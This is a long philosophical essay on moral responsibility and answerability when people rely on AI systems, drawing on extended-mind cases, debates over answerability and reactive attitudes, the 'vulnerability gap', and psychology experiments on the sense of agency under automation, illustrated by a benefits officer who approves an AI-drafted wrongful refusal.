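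The first three cases show that relying on a machine need not weaken agency. They also show that a device can add to what a person has to answer for. Before Riku had the helmet, he couldn't detect a colleague's distress, so it would have been unfair to blame him for ignoring it. Once he wears the helmet, the colleague can reasonably ask him why he walked past.

The three harmful cases are less convincing as a group. Reko does seem to lose something essential if he no longer makes his own choices. Jari, however, may still reason well from false memories, as people with false beliefs often do. Not knowing the facts would excuse particular acts, but he would remain a moral agent. Sari still does the right thing at first, but she loses her sense that the reasons are hers.

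Telakivi and colleagues expect that all three would probably recover if they gave up their devices. But they warn that people may find a device hard to give up, and that abilities can decline from disuse. They think it is acceptable to lose some skills to technology, but perhaps not the capacity to make moral decisions.

### Whether harmful devices fall outside the agent

Telakivi and colleagues notice an asymmetry in how they describe their cases, each of which consists of a person and a device that does part of the person's thinking. They count the person and the device together as the moral agent in the cases of Mari, Riku and Lisa, but with Reko, Jari and Sari they find it more natural to say that the person is the agent and that the device gets in the way.

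Their defence starts from the three conditions, by which anything that has these capacities is a moral agent. They propose to reverse this, so that whatever gives an agent the capacities is part of that agent. On this view, Mari's shirt is part of her because it gives her a capacity, while Reko's assistant is not part of him because it takes one away.

People draw similar distinctions when there is no device. Telakivi and colleagues also describe Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD, whose coach praises him when he stays calm and attributes his outbursts to the condition. This is humane and may well be right, but it is a decision about how to treat Ilari and doesn't show that the ADHD is outside him.

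The rule is hard to defend when the same device does both good and harm. Reko's assistant worked well at first. If it was part of him in the first month and an intrusion by the sixth, its status changed even though his connection to it did not. Or suppose that Riku's helmet, which usually reads faces correctly, misreads a colleague's grief as boredom, and he tells her a joke. If the helmet's successes belong to Riku and its failures do not, he can take credit for every kindness and excuse every blunder, which we don't let people with ordinary eyesight do.

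One could repair the rule by applying it to the capacity as a whole. The helmet would then be part of Riku because it generally enables him to read faces, and both its mistakes and its successes would be his. This fits Telakivi and colleagues' emphasis on capacities, and Clark and Chalmers's view that Twin Otto's wrong address is his own false belief.

Jari's case is still a problem for the repaired rule. If his device improves his memory most of the time, the rule implies that its false memories are his as well. His case can sensibly be distinguished from Twin Otto's, because Twin Otto wrote the wrong address himself, whereas Jari's device invented the events. But a rule based on where the information came from would also put some helpful devices outside the agent, including Riku's helmet, since Riku didn't produce its readings.

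The asymmetry follows from a principle, but the principle can't settle who is responsible. We have to decide whether Reko still makes free choices before we can say whether the assistant is part of him or outside him. Excusing Reko because the assistant was an outside influence would therefore be circular. If anything excuses him, it is his loss of control.

### Joint responsibility

In *Beyond the Skin Bag*, the anthropologist Hanson (2009) argues that if an action requires several participants, human or not, all of them together perform it. For example, a student who finds a book through an online catalogue forms an "extended agency" with the database, hardware and software. Hanson thinks that responsibility lies with whoever or whatever performed the act, so an extended agency can be responsible. He calls this joint responsibility and contrasts it with "moral individualism", the view that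 only human beings are responsible.

In Hanson's main example, two people plan a murder. One provokes the victim into chasing him into the street, and the other runs the victim down with a car. Hanson agrees that only the two people could choose freely and foresee the consequences, and he doesn't think the car is responsible by itself. But he argues that nobody can be responsible for a killing that didn't happen, and that this one could not have happened without the car. He concludes that the people and the car are responsible together.

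This argument proves too much, because the murder also needed a victim who ran into the street, and he surely does not share responsibility for it. Hanson admits in a note that petrol, the weather and the state of the road also contribute, and he disregards anything trivial or constant. The victim is neither, so excluding him requires another test. The obvious one is whether he intended the killing or could have foreseen it, and the car would fail that test too.

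A moral individualist can say that the car only caused the death, while the murderers were morally responsible for it. Hanson replies that we can't always separate the contributions. His example is Eurotransplant, a computerised system that ranks patients waiting for donor organs. He argues that if such a system learned as it went along, we would eventually be unable to tell the people's contribution from the software's. We would have to hold the whole responsible, just as we hold a person responsible without separating the effects of genes and childhood. In the benefits office, however, the contributions are easy to separate, because the system misread the payment and the officer didn't check.

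Hanson's other argument concerns a girl who learns to ride a bicycle, later drives a car, and finally becomes President of the United States, with the power to order a nuclear attack. Her responsibility grows greatly, although she is the same person. Hanson says this is because she belongs to a different extended agency each time. A moral individualist can explain it more simply by saying that people must take more care when they can do more harm. The same is true of the officer, whose mistakes can hurt three times as many people if the system lets him decide three times as many claims in a day.

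### Agency in the human part alone

Heersmink accepts that extended agents exist but rejects Hanson's conclusion about responsibility. Hanson had suggested that when a court takes away a reckless driver's licence, it punishes the combination of driver and car by breaking it up. Heersmink objects that a car can't suffer a penalty or respond to the threat of one, so we can hold only the human controller responsible for what the combination does.

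Heersmink illustrates this with Apple Maps. Soon after Apple introduced it in 2012, the program directed drivers onto a taxiway at an airport in Alaska and sent others bound for the Australian town of Mildura into a national park. Apple removed the executive in charge. Heersmink thinks drivers would also have been partly accountable for an accident, because they can be expected to question directions that lead onto a taxiway. Holding the program accountable as well would have benefited no one.

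The philosopher Ronald Giere, whom Heersmink discusses, denies that such combinations are agents and holds that their human members are the only source of agency. One can defend a similar position on the grounds that an autonomous agent must be able to experience itself as the source of its actions, know what it intends and reflect on whether to go ahead. A notebook or a navigation program has no such experience, so it might be part of a person's thinking without being part of the agent who decides. Clark and Chalmers leave some room for this, since they allow that experiences may depend only on what happens inside the body, although they also think that the self extends beyond it.

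Heersmink's reply to Giere also counts against the argument from experience. We say that a whole person acts, even though intentions form in the front of the brain and the arms and legs have none of their own. If a blind man uses his cane as readily as his own hand, Heersmink sees no reason to exclude the cane from the agent. Similarly, the fact that experience occurs in one part of a system doesn't show that only this part is the agent.

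The human-only view is more useful, though, for questions of answerability. Otto may need his notebook to remember why he did something, but only Otto understands the question and can apologise. The argument should rest on the capacity to experience oneself as an agent, not on how a particular act felt. Otherwise an officer could escape responsibility by approving letters so mechanically that none felt like his doing.

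### What the officer has to answer for

Telakivi and colleagues report that Clowes, Smart and Heersmink think the biggest questions about responsibility, autonomy, privacy and manipulation stay the same whether a device is part of the mind or an outside influence. This is hard to reconcile with their discussion of Janet, in which counting the device as part of her mind seems to shift responsibility from the developer to her. The two are consistent if the classification only suggests whom to question first. Either way, we would have to find out whether Janet could have noticed a pattern in the candidates she rejected, and whether the developer had tested for bias.

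The officer and his system don't fit either label well. They are a poor example of A[E], because the system could go on reading claims and drafting refusals if the department removed the officer, whereas Riku's helmet does nothing useful without Riku. They look more like A+E, except that only the officer can understand the claimant's question.

By the three conditions, the officer was a moral agent when he approved the letter. The system did not prevent him from opening the file, thinking about what he found or acting on it. The quota made this harder and may reduce his blame. If, like Reko, he had stopped making real choices about the drafts, he might still have to answer for letting that habit form.

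On any of these views, he owes the claimant an explanation for approving the refusal without reading the bank letter. If the system is part of his mind, he must also answer for misreading the payment, since that was his own mistake. If only he is an agent, he answers for trusting the draft, and it matters that the department chose the system and he did not. If he and the system are jointly responsible for the refusal, he would still have to explain it on behalf of both.

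If he and the AI tool form one agent, he should tell the claimant "I misread your payment"; if they don't, he should say "I relied on a draft that was wrong". She would learn much the same facts from either reply, and after either she could fairly ask why he hadn't opened the file.

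## Why answering for outcomes is treated as part of moral agency

Suppose the department notices its mistake without any complaint. It pays the claimant what it owes her and sends her an automatic message about the correction. Nobody explains the refusal, and the officer who approved it never learns that it was wrong. She has her money, so it is not obvious what an answer from him would add.

Philosophers have given at least three arguments that something is still missing. One concerns what responsibility is, another how people stay capable of acting responsibly, and the third the dignity of the people on both sides of a decision. All three support the view that someone should answer the claimant, but they differ over whether an officer who never answers anyone becomes less of a moral agent.

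### Responsibility as being open to questions

According to the conceptual argument, answerability is part of what responsibility means. *Answerability Without Answers* (2014) describes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon as perhaps the argument's best-known defender, and defines answering for an act as giving reasons that at least purport to justify it. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Smith (2012) defends a version inspired by Scanlon's early work, although Scanlon later stopped tying moral appraisal to a demand for justification.

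Smith holds that a person is responsible for something if it would make sense to ask him to justify it. Asking makes sense only if the thing reflects his own judgement of what he has reason to do. Nobody is responsible for his height, because "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for a cause. But Smith holds people responsible for much that they don't deliberately choose, including most of their beliefs, desires and emotions, what they notice, and many things they unintentionally fail to do.

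The officer went on to the next claim without ever deciding to leave the bank letter unread. On Smith's account, his inattention probably still reflects a judgement, perhaps that a tidy draft was good enough, so the claimant can ask him to defend it. The system's misreading of the payment doesn't reflect his judgement, unless the system counts as part of his mind. He can tell the claimant how it happened, but it would make no sense to ask him to justify it.

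Smith requires only that the question make sense in principle, even if nobody is in a position to ask it. The person need not have thought about his reasons at the time or remember them afterwards. On this account, staff are just as answerable when their office stops them from answering, for example if the switchboard never puts the claimant's call through to the officer.

In *Deep Responsibility*, Smith extends the idea beyond morality. She argues that people can fairly be criticized for their beliefs and taste because they can be asked to justify them in the same way. If the officer had written the letter himself, the claimant could also have asked him to defend its wording.

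### One kind of responsibility or three

Smith was replying to the philosopher David Shoemaker (*Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, 2011), who uses "answerability" more narrowly, for one of three kinds of responsibility. According to a review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability their judgement, and accountability their regard for others. Smith reports that, for Shoemaker, people are accountable if others may sanction them, for example by showing resentment, when they break the basic demands of a relationship. This doesn't require an institution, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense does.

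Shoemaker tries to separate the three with examples, which Smith retells. In one, a mother still cares about her son, a serial killer, although she judges him to be worthless. Shoemaker thinks that asking her to justify this would be pointless, but that her devotion still reveals who she is. Smith suspects the mother does have reasons, which come from her history with her son. A woman who gave the same boy up for adoption at birth would presumably not feel that way. Smith admits she can't prove this.

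Smith's better reply is to question whether people are responsible for something just because it reveals who they are. Obsessive-compulsive disorder deeply affects what a person feels and does, yet most of us don't hold people responsible for having it. If we call Joe a coward for not visiting an injured friend in hospital, and then learn that he has a severe form of the disorder, we take it back. Smith concludes that we call people cowardly only if we think it makes sense to ask them to defend their conduct.

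Another pair of examples concerns a married couple, George and Martha. In the first, George gives Martha her least favourite flowers every anniversary, despite her hints, and she is disappointed. In the second, she discovers that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks that George is only answerable for the flowers but accountable for the affairs. Smith points out that Martha might one year lose her temper over the flowers. George would have done nothing new, so her anger couldn't change the kind of responsibility he bears. His affairs are a more serious failure, not one that involves a different kind of responsibility. This seems right, although the case of the mother remains open.

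The dispute affects how much people could lose if AI eroded their habit of forming judgements. After years of approving drafts, an officer might no longer have any view of the claims he signs. On Shoemaker's scheme, claimants might have no judgement of his to question, but they could still resent his lack of regard for them. If Smith is right, the officer is responsible only for what others can sensibly ask him to justify, so the loss would be greater. But it would rarely be complete, because indifference to other people's claims is an attitude that others can ask him to justify.

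### When people invent their reasons

The conceptual argument seems to assume that people can say why they acted, and often they can't. Vallor and Vierkant cite research on confabulation, in which people give reasons that didn't actually cause their actions, or leave out morally important ones. If the claimant asks why the officer approved the draft, the officer may say he judged the system reliable on compensation payments, when in fact he was tired and wanted to go home. Vallor and Vierkant add that language models also often confabulate when people challenge them to explain their errors. If the officer's reasons are no more trustworthy than the machine's, it is unclear why his answer should matter more.

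Smith considers similar evidence from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that people reach most moral judgements by quick intuition and look for arguments afterwards. She replies that an intuition can itself contain a judgement. Someone who sincerely believes in equality may still treat a job applicant's race as a reason for distrust, and it makes sense to challenge her about that, whatever she claims to believe. Smith grants that no experiment has settled whether quick reactions generally contain judgements. Even if they do, this shows only that it is fair to challenge the person, who may still give a false answer.

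O'Brien (2021), in *Answerability Without Reasons*, denies that answerability depends on reasons. She starts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's observation that intentional actions are those to which a certain kind of "why?" question applies. O'Brien argues that we answer for such actions because they fall under practical standards, whereas most philosophers think we answer for them because we do them for reasons. Others can criticise how well we carry out our plans, as well as how well we deliberate. On this view, the claimant could fault an officer who meant to open her file but forgot, without needing a true account of his motives.

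Vallor and Vierkant, following Duff and Kiener, count apologies, remedies and reforms as answers. A person can offer any of these without accurately knowing his own motives. Someone who hits another person without thinking can recognise that the victim is entitled to ask why, even if he has no reason to give. The officer could admit that he doesn't know why he skipped the file, then reopen the claim and check the other refusals he signed that week.

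This wider notion meets the objection, but it weakens the link between answering and moral agency. If paying compensation counts as answering, an organisation such as Air Canada can answer even if no person in it does. Vallor and Vierkant limit the problem by requiring an answer from someone whose own capacity for responsible agency is involved in the harm, whether or not that person is to blame. An apology also requires someone who understands what was wrong, so a system that prints "sorry" has not apologised.

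### Resentment as a starting point

The developmental argument begins with the emotions people feel when they hold one another responsible. P. F. Strawson described these in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), an essay on whether anyone can be responsible if earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything we do. In *Responsibility*, Shoemaker (2020) explains that one side in this debate justified punishment by its good effects, such as deterring crime. The other thought wrongdoers must deserve their punishment, and that they could not deserve it if determinism were true.

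Strawson wrote about what he called reactive attitudes, which include resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings. A man resents a stranger who steps on his foot, but his resentment fades if he learns that somebody pushed the stranger or that it was an accident. Strawson concluded that determinism isn't an excuse of this kind, because it would apply to everybody all the time, while these excuses apply only in particular cases.

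He also thought that people could not give up these attitudes, and that being vulnerable to them is part of having relationships at all. As Shoemaker puts it, demanding a justification for the whole practice would be demanding a justification for being human. Within the practice, resentment is appropriate because of what a person did and his attitude in doing it. If the officer couldn't be bothered with the claimant's file, her resentment is appropriate whether or not it makes him more careful. Strawson accepted that such reactions help regulate behaviour, but he did not base responsibility on this.

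### Agency as a skill that others help to maintain

Victoria McGeer and Manuel Vargas keep Strawson's emphasis on these emotions, but they give the practice of holding people responsible a purpose. In *Two Ways of Socializing Moral Responsibility*, Holroyd distinguishes the claim that social practices constitute responsibility from the question of whether and why we might want such practices. Strawson thought that question had no general answer. McGeer and Vargas answer that holding people responsible helps make them responsible.

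Vallor and Vierkant draw on this approach when they compare responsible agency to a skill such as mountain biking. A biker gets some feedback from the trail, but moral feedback has to come from other people, because moral norms are shared and people keep renegotiating them. McGeer argues that we learn to follow these norms by noticing how others respond to us and responding in turn. Justified blame directed at the right person can make them more aware of their faults, better at moral reasoning and more alert to how easily they can hurt people.

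Suppose the claimant reaches the officer and tells him that she had to borrow the rent from her sister. He is ashamed, and the next time he sees a large deposit on a claim, he opens the bank letter. If she had instead filed a complaint that another team handled, he would have learned nothing from her.

On this approach, it makes sense to hold people responsible even if they don't fully know or control their own motives, as long as they can improve and others give them the feedback they need. Vargas calls the aim of this practice "building better beings". The officer can become more careful even if he never finds out why he was careless.

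Unlike the conceptual justification, the developmental argument depends on the consequences of holding people to account. It would fail if being held to account did not make people better agents or keep them from getting worse. Kiener's *Varieties of answerability* (2023) describes answering as appropriate because of an intrinsic connection between a person's conduct and moral agency, not because it has good consequences.

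There is some reason for doubt, because Tierney points out in *How Can We Answer for Answerability?* that people who have to justify themselves often become more confident in their reasons and refuse to change. An officer whom the claimant shouts at may spend the call defending himself and come away convinced that claimants are unreasonable. Vallor and Vierkant do say that reactions improve people only if they are appropriate and neither exaggerated nor misdirected. So the argument does not show that agency suffers whenever such a confrontation no longer happens.

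In *Responsibility and Reciprocity* (2018), Duff argues that someone who calls another person to account must treat them with respect, listen seriously to their answer and be ready to answer to them in turn. The questioner also needs the standing to ask. If a man fails to meet a friend for a drink, he owes the friend an explanation, but he can tell a curious stranger that it is none of her business. The claimant clearly has standing to question the officer. So does a supervisor who set the quota and now demands to know why the officer didn't read the file, but on Duff's view she should be ready to answer for the quota.

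A sceptic who accepts all this might still ask why the officer's skill matters, since a software update that recognised exempt payments would probably prevent more wrongful refusals than one ashamed officer. The philosopher Gogoshin goes further and argues that a machine which reliably follows moral norms would count as a responsible agent. Vallor and Vierkant reply that responsibility practices aim both to improve conduct and to develop agents who understand moral reasons. They also argue that a machine behaves better only because its designers, users and regulators understand those reasons. If they are right, somebody has to maintain the skill even when the system rarely makes mistakes.

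### The vulnerability gap

Vallor and Vierkant use the developmental argument to explain what AI threatens. One can lay out their reasoning in five steps:

1. People develop and maintain responsible agency through exchanges with those whom their actions affect.
2. These exchanges work because both sides are vulnerable. The agent can harm the other person, and her reaction can cause him shame, guilt or exclusion.
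3. The machine parts of an AI system feel nothing, so they cannot take part.
4. The people behind the system could take part, but their work is usually so divided that none of them stands in the right relationship to the person harmed.
5. So the exchange often fails to happen. Nobody answers the person who was harmed, and nobody becomes more responsible through her reaction.

The vulnerability gap therefore involves the people behind the system as well as the machine. Vallor and Vierkant illustrate it with two medical errors. In the first case, a clinician misdiagnoses a patient, leaving him permanently disabled. Even in hindsight, she doesn't know why she misjudged his symptoms, but they both know she has to answer for it. Even if her mistake was blameless, his pain and sense of betrayal may make her more discerning or lead her to check her guesses with a colleague more often.

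In the second case, the patient uploads his test results and receives a diagnosis from an autonomous system. The medical professional involved never meets patients. She works on a team with engineers, data scientists and researchers, and occasionally samples the system's diagnoses to see how well it performs. The same error leaves the patient with the same disability, but he never entrusted himself to anyone on the team and doesn't know whom to ask. It may not occur to the medical professional that she owes him an answer, and it isn't clear that she owes him one any more than the data scientists do.

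Vallor and Vierkant argue that ignorance of the system's workings doesn't explain the difference, because the clinician doesn't understand her own mistake either. They imagine that the professional in the second case is also the system's inventor, builder and sole user. She may be just as unsure why it went wrong, but now it seems clear that she must answer to the patient. They conclude that the trouble comes from having many hands involved, not from a lack of knowledge and control.

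This last case supports the claim about who owes an answer more than it supports the claim about agency. The inventor would be the right person to ask, but if she never met the patient, she might feel little when she read his complaint. Even when one person is clearly answerable, the patient's reaction may not change her.

The benefits officer resembles the clinician more than the professional who takes samples. His name is on the letter, the claimant can ring him, and he could have opened her file. He would lose this relationship with claimants if the department let the system send refusals by itself and had him check one in fifty. Few claimants would then have an officer who had dealt with their case, and he would see their refusals mainly as a percentage, though the average error rate might fall.

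Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that companies and bureaucracies had vulnerability gaps before AI. They think AI worsens the problem because organisations use it to automate parts of jobs, and each automated part can open a new gap. They also describe "agency disintegration", in which a process that one person once deliberately carried out breaks into fragments. An artist who types a prompt and picks one of the resulting images still knows what she is doing and controls what happens to the image, but the software has made many of the choices in between. They report that some artists who would be ashamed of copying a colleague show little concern when critics accuse their image generator of copying. This evidence comes from online conversations, so it doesn't show how common the reaction is or whether working with the software caused it.

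A person can also deal with the public directly but be unable to take part in a useful exchange. In another of Vallor and Vierkant's examples, an airline desk agent meets stranded passengers. Ten years earlier, they say, she could have called the operations department and argued on a passenger's behalf. Now automated systems rebook the flights and reroute the bags, and she can do little more than point to an app. The passengers know it would be unfair to be angry with her. If they shout at her anyway, she suffers for it, but she can't put anything right or learn to do better. Vallor and Vierkant consider this a moral injury to her, because she has no chance to exercise her agency in a situation that calls for it.

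Putting the officer's name and telephone number on every letter from the benefits office would expose him to claimants. The example suggests that this would help him maintain his agency only if he also had the time to read files and the power to reverse refusals. Otherwise the department would have put him in the same position as the desk agent.

Organisations might try to make up for such gaps by developing good character as groups. The philosopher Astola proposes that groups aim for stable virtues instead of only assigning blame for the past. Vallor and Vierkant doubt that this would solve the problem. Astola's groups need a collective identity, but many separate organisations usually build and run an AI system. Even at a virtuous airline, heavy automation might leave staff able to offer a passenger only a sincere apology.

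### Bearing the weight of a decision

The medical cases are about errors, but Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that people lose something even when an AI system reaches the same conclusion as a human expert. She focuses on important decisions by people who already have duties to those affected, such as doctors to their patients, judges to defendants, or citizens to one another.

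Susienka's argument about those affected starts from "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are entitled to simply as human moral agents. She holds that a judge who sends someone to prison for life shows this respect only if he takes responsibility for applying that sentence to this person, aware of what it will do to her life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. In her view, an AI system can't bear it because it has no self-consciousness and shares none of our vulnerability. A judge who merely reads out the system's recommendation doesn't bear it either, so he fails the defendant even if the sentence is correct.

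Susienka adds that an AI system treats people as statistics. It might judge a patient by the chance that someone like her will recover, whereas she deserves a judgement about her own case. This point is weaker, since doctors also estimate a patient's chances from earlier patients' outcomes, and judges compare defendants with previous offenders. A good doctor or judge also asks whether the general pattern fits the person in front of them. The officer would have done this if he had opened the bank letter and seen that this deposit was not savings.

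Human decision-makers can fail in the same way without AI. An officer who stamps forty paper files an hour gives none of the claimants much recognition. Susienka defends a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, but she doubts that having a person check and override the system's output is enough. She thinks such people will rarely disagree with it, because of psychological pressure and workplace incentives. A right to a human decision would therefore do little for a claimant whose officer had forty more drafts to clear before evening. To respect the claimant as Susienka requires, the officer needs enough time to form his own judgement.

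Susienka also argues that people who hand over such decisions diminish themselves. She takes the phrase "effective responsibility" from the philosopher John Dewey, who thought people lose this sense of responsibility for their society when they feel shut out of shaping it. If AI systems worked out citizens' preferences from their data and acted for them, citizens might stop seeing their society's decisions as theirs. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to one defendant after another is repeatedly prompted to ask whether the law is just, and he would be prompted less often if a system applied it for him.

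This part of the argument includes a prediction about how people's capacities change over time. Dewey wrote in 1937 about political exclusion, and Susienka extends his point to AI by analogy. The analogy is reasonable, but she offers no measurements of judges' or citizens' capacities before and after they began to rely on AI.

Duff gives another reason to think that the decision-maker's dignity is at stake, one that does not depend on a prediction. He observes in *Responsibility and Reciprocity* that trying people for crimes against humanity treats them as human beings who can answer to their fellows, not as monsters outside the human community. Calling someone to account is, in this sense, a way of respecting him. If the department treats the officer's approval as a formality and never asks him about it, it denies him some of that respect, even though he may well be relieved not to be asked.

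### When a gap might be welcome

John Danaher argued in 2022 that some responsibility gaps are welcome because they relieve people of tragic choices, in which every option involves a serious moral loss. Suppose the benefits office also runs a hardship fund, which has only enough money left to help one of two families who are about to lose their homes. The officer has to turn one family away, and he may feel guilty for years whichever he chooses. If an AI system ranks the applications, no officer has to choose.

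Susienka's argument counts against this. She writes that a life-changing decision about another person "ought not leave us cold". On her view, the family who get nothing deserve someone who takes responsibility for the decision and understands what it means for them. The officer's distress would be part of treating them with respect, so the system would deny them that respect by sparing him the distress.

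But Susienka does not show, or claim to show, that this respect always outweighs the cost to the officer. An officer who had to make such choices every day might become numb, and the families would then lose the recognition anyway. She accepts that AI might sometimes be the best option overall, for example when the alternative is a long delay. She also doesn't want to stop people from choosing an AI judge, as someone who has suffered from biased courts might. She insists only that we admit what we give up by using AI.

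Sparing an officer a tragic choice does not require a responsibility gap either. Under Eurotransplant, the organ-ranking system in Hanson's example, no doctor has to pick between two patients. Someone still answers for how the system chooses if the people who set the ranking criteria defend them in public. A hardship fund could work the same way. The family who lost would know whom to ask about the criteria, but they still might not meet anyone who had considered what the refusal meant for them. This would address much of Danaher's concern but only part of Susienka's.

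In any case, refusing the claim was not a tragic choice, because the rules exempted the claimant's compensation payment and finding the right decision would have taken the officer a few minutes. Danaher's argument may justify some gaps in transplant medicine or emergency aid, but it does not justify a benefits office leaving ordinary claims unread.

### Which arguments imply that agency weakens

The conceptual argument implies only that a duty is neglected. On Smith's account, the officer is answerable because his conduct reflects his judgement, even if nobody ever asks him about it. If he hangs up on the claimant, he neglects a duty to her that he could still fulfil.

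The developmental argument implies that agency itself weakens. If people maintain their moral skill through the reactions of those they affect, then an officer who never encounters these reactions should gradually become worse at noticing and weighing moral reasons. This could happen without his breaking any duty.

The dignity argument implies that an officer who decides a claimant's case without considering her neglects a duty to her, and that this wrong is complete as soon as the decision is made. It also implies that the officer is harmed, partly through a loss of capacity. The claim about lost capacity depends on much the same claim about practice as the developmental argument.

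An officer who approves a refusal without reading it wrongs the claimant as much on his last day before retirement as a new recruit would, although one more unread file will hardly change his abilities. A clerk who spends ten years approving parking permit decisions that the system always gets right may wrong nobody. If McGeer and Vargas are right, his moral skill at work could still decline, because no applicant ever has cause to question him.

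## What working with AI does to people's sense of responsibility

The developmental argument depends on people feeling something when they learn that their decision hurt someone. If the officer sees the refusal as the system's doing, the claimant's call may annoy him but is unlikely to shame him. Experiments can test whether working with a machine makes people feel less responsible. Psychologists began by studying how people behave when they share a duty with other people.

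In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané asked students in New York to discuss their personal problems over an intercom, each alone in a room. One of the voices was a recording of a student who seemed to have a seizure. Among students who believed nobody else could hear him, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62 per cent of those who believed one other student was listening and 31 per cent of those who believed four others were.

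Darley and Latané called their explanation diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each listener felt less of the duty to help when others shared it. But the experiment recorded what students did, and a student might also have stayed in the room because he assumed someone else had already gone to help. To learn how responsible people feel, researchers have to ask them or find an indirect measure.

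### Other people and orders

Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2018), in *Losing Control in Social Situations*, asked people how much control they felt. Participants watched a balloon inflate on a screen and could press a button to stop it before it hit a pin. They lost up to 30 points if they stopped it and at least 80 if it burst. In some rounds they played alone. In others, a second player could stop the balloon instead, in which case the participant lost no points. The second player was a computer program, but participants thought it was a person they had met at the laboratory.

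Beyer and colleagues analysed only the rounds in which the participant stopped the balloon. In those rounds, the 20 participants had the same control over the points whether or not the second player was there, but they rated their control about half a point lower, on an eight-point scale, when the second player was present. Beyer and colleagues suggest that guessing what someone else will do makes it harder to decide when to act, and that this difficulty weakens the feeling of control.

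This feeling is part of the sense of agency, the experience of causing and controlling one's actions and their effects. The sense of agency is different from feeling responsible. Williams's lorry driver may feel terribly responsible for the child's death without feeling that he controlled it, while the officer may feel fully in control of his mouse as he clicks "approve" but feel no responsibility for the refusal.

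In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) measured both. Women in groups of three took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent could press a key that gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the agent five cents. In one condition, the agent chose freely while the commander watched. In the other, the commander decided and the agent had to obey.

On average, participants rated their responsibility at 89 per cent when they acted freely, 41 per cent when they followed orders, and 81.5 per cent when they gave the orders. So when the person following orders felt less responsible, the person in the room who had given the orders still reported feeling responsible.

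The officer may reject an AI recommendation, so it isn't an order, though it may come close to one where managers expect staff to follow the system. If he feels less responsible because he did what the system recommended, there is no commander to feel responsible in his place. The nearest equivalents are the managers who told staff to use the system, and they never see the file.

### Measuring agency by the perception of time

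People who rate their own responsibility may give the answer they think they should. Psychologists therefore also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. When someone deliberately causes an event, the action and the event seem closer together in time than they are.

*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) describes the original procedure. Participants watch a clock hand that goes round once every 2.56 seconds. In some rounds they press a key, which sounds a tone a quarter of a second later, and they report where the hand was when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone. In other rounds the key press or the tone occurs alone. The press seems later, and the tone earlier, when the press causes the tone. The effect disappears if the movement is involuntary. Many researchers now just ask participants to estimate the interval between the press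 and the tone, and interpret a longer estimate as a weaker sense of agency.

Caspar and colleagues used this simpler method. Participants estimated the interval between key press and tone at 437 milliseconds on average when they acted freely and 487 when they acted under orders. As commanders, they said that they felt responsible, but their estimates were almost the same when they ordered the act (477) as when they only watched (475).

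Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders reported the responsibility they knew they should feel. They also admit that the comparison with free agents is flawed because the commanders spoke while the agents pressed a key, and the effect may depend on bodily movement. If it does, the estimates don't show that the commanders were insincere.

Intentional binding is also so noisy, according to Wen and colleagues, that researchers need many trials and must compare averages. It agrees with people's own ratings in some studies but not in others. Wen and colleagues suggest that it may partly reflect how a causal link affects the perception of time, whereas ratings also draw on inference and expectation. Estimates of time intervals also don't measure whether someone thinks he owes another person an explanation.

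### Automation and the sense of agency

An early study of automation used both measures. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, asked thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA to supervise a simulated aircraft. None of them was an expert in controlling one. When another aircraft appeared on the flight path, the heading had to change. The participants did this at four levels of automation:

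1. The participant chose a new heading, set it with a wheel and pressed a button to engage it.
2. The automation chose the heading, and the participant set and engaged it.
3. The automation chose and set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
4. The automation did everything, and the participant watched.

After a delay of 0.75 to 2.25 seconds, a message showed whether the aircraft had avoided the conflict. Participants estimated the delay. After each set of nine trials, they also rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

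The estimates grew longer and the ratings fell with each step up in automation. The first three levels all ended with the same press of a button, but the press felt less like the cause of the result when the automation had already chosen the heading. The third level closely resembles the benefits office, where the system reads the claim and drafts the letter before the officer clicks.

The study has weaknesses besides its size. The estimates did not differ significantly at the shortest delay. Each participant also worked at all four levels of automation, and Wen and colleagues warn that people who notice different conditions tend to rate them differently even if they feel the same. Finally, participants did contribute less as automation increased. Berberian and colleagues note that the ratings matched this decrease, so they are not evidence that automation gives people a false picture of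 their own role.

By contrast, *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) reviews several studies of automation in which help from a machine strengthened people's sense of agency. In one, players moved a dot on a screen with controls that responded late, and a computer program ignored their wrong commands. The program reduced the players' control, but they felt more in control because they did better. In a similar experiment, the feeling persisted even when the experimenters told players that the program had improved their performance.

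If an AI system helps an officer clear his files faster and with fewer complaints, he might feel more in command of his work even though he now reads almost none of the files. His sense of agency would then be a poor guide to how much he controls.

### Felt responsibility when an AI takes part

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people who had overseen a simulated delivery drone whether an accident was their fault, a question that participants in the aircraft study did not have to consider.

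Each participant watched ten videos of drone flights. In every flight something went wrong, such as bad weather, and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the first nine flights, the available actions always included a correct one. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

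People who could select only one action felt less responsible than each of the groups with two, four or six actions, whose ratings did not differ significantly from one another. The group with one action also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. This fits the usual philosophical view that responsibility requires both control and knowledge.

Cutting the choice from six actions to four or two did not significantly improve participants' decisions. Participants with one action decided faster and chose correctly more often, but this was also the restriction that made them feel less responsible.

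The paper's abstract and results section conflict on the AI's responsibility. According to the abstract, judgements of the AI's responsibility, and of the developer's, did not change between conditions. The results section has the same finding for the developer but a significant difference for the AI between the group with one action and the group with six. It doesn't specify which group held the AI more responsible, and it presents the ratings in boxplots without a table of means.

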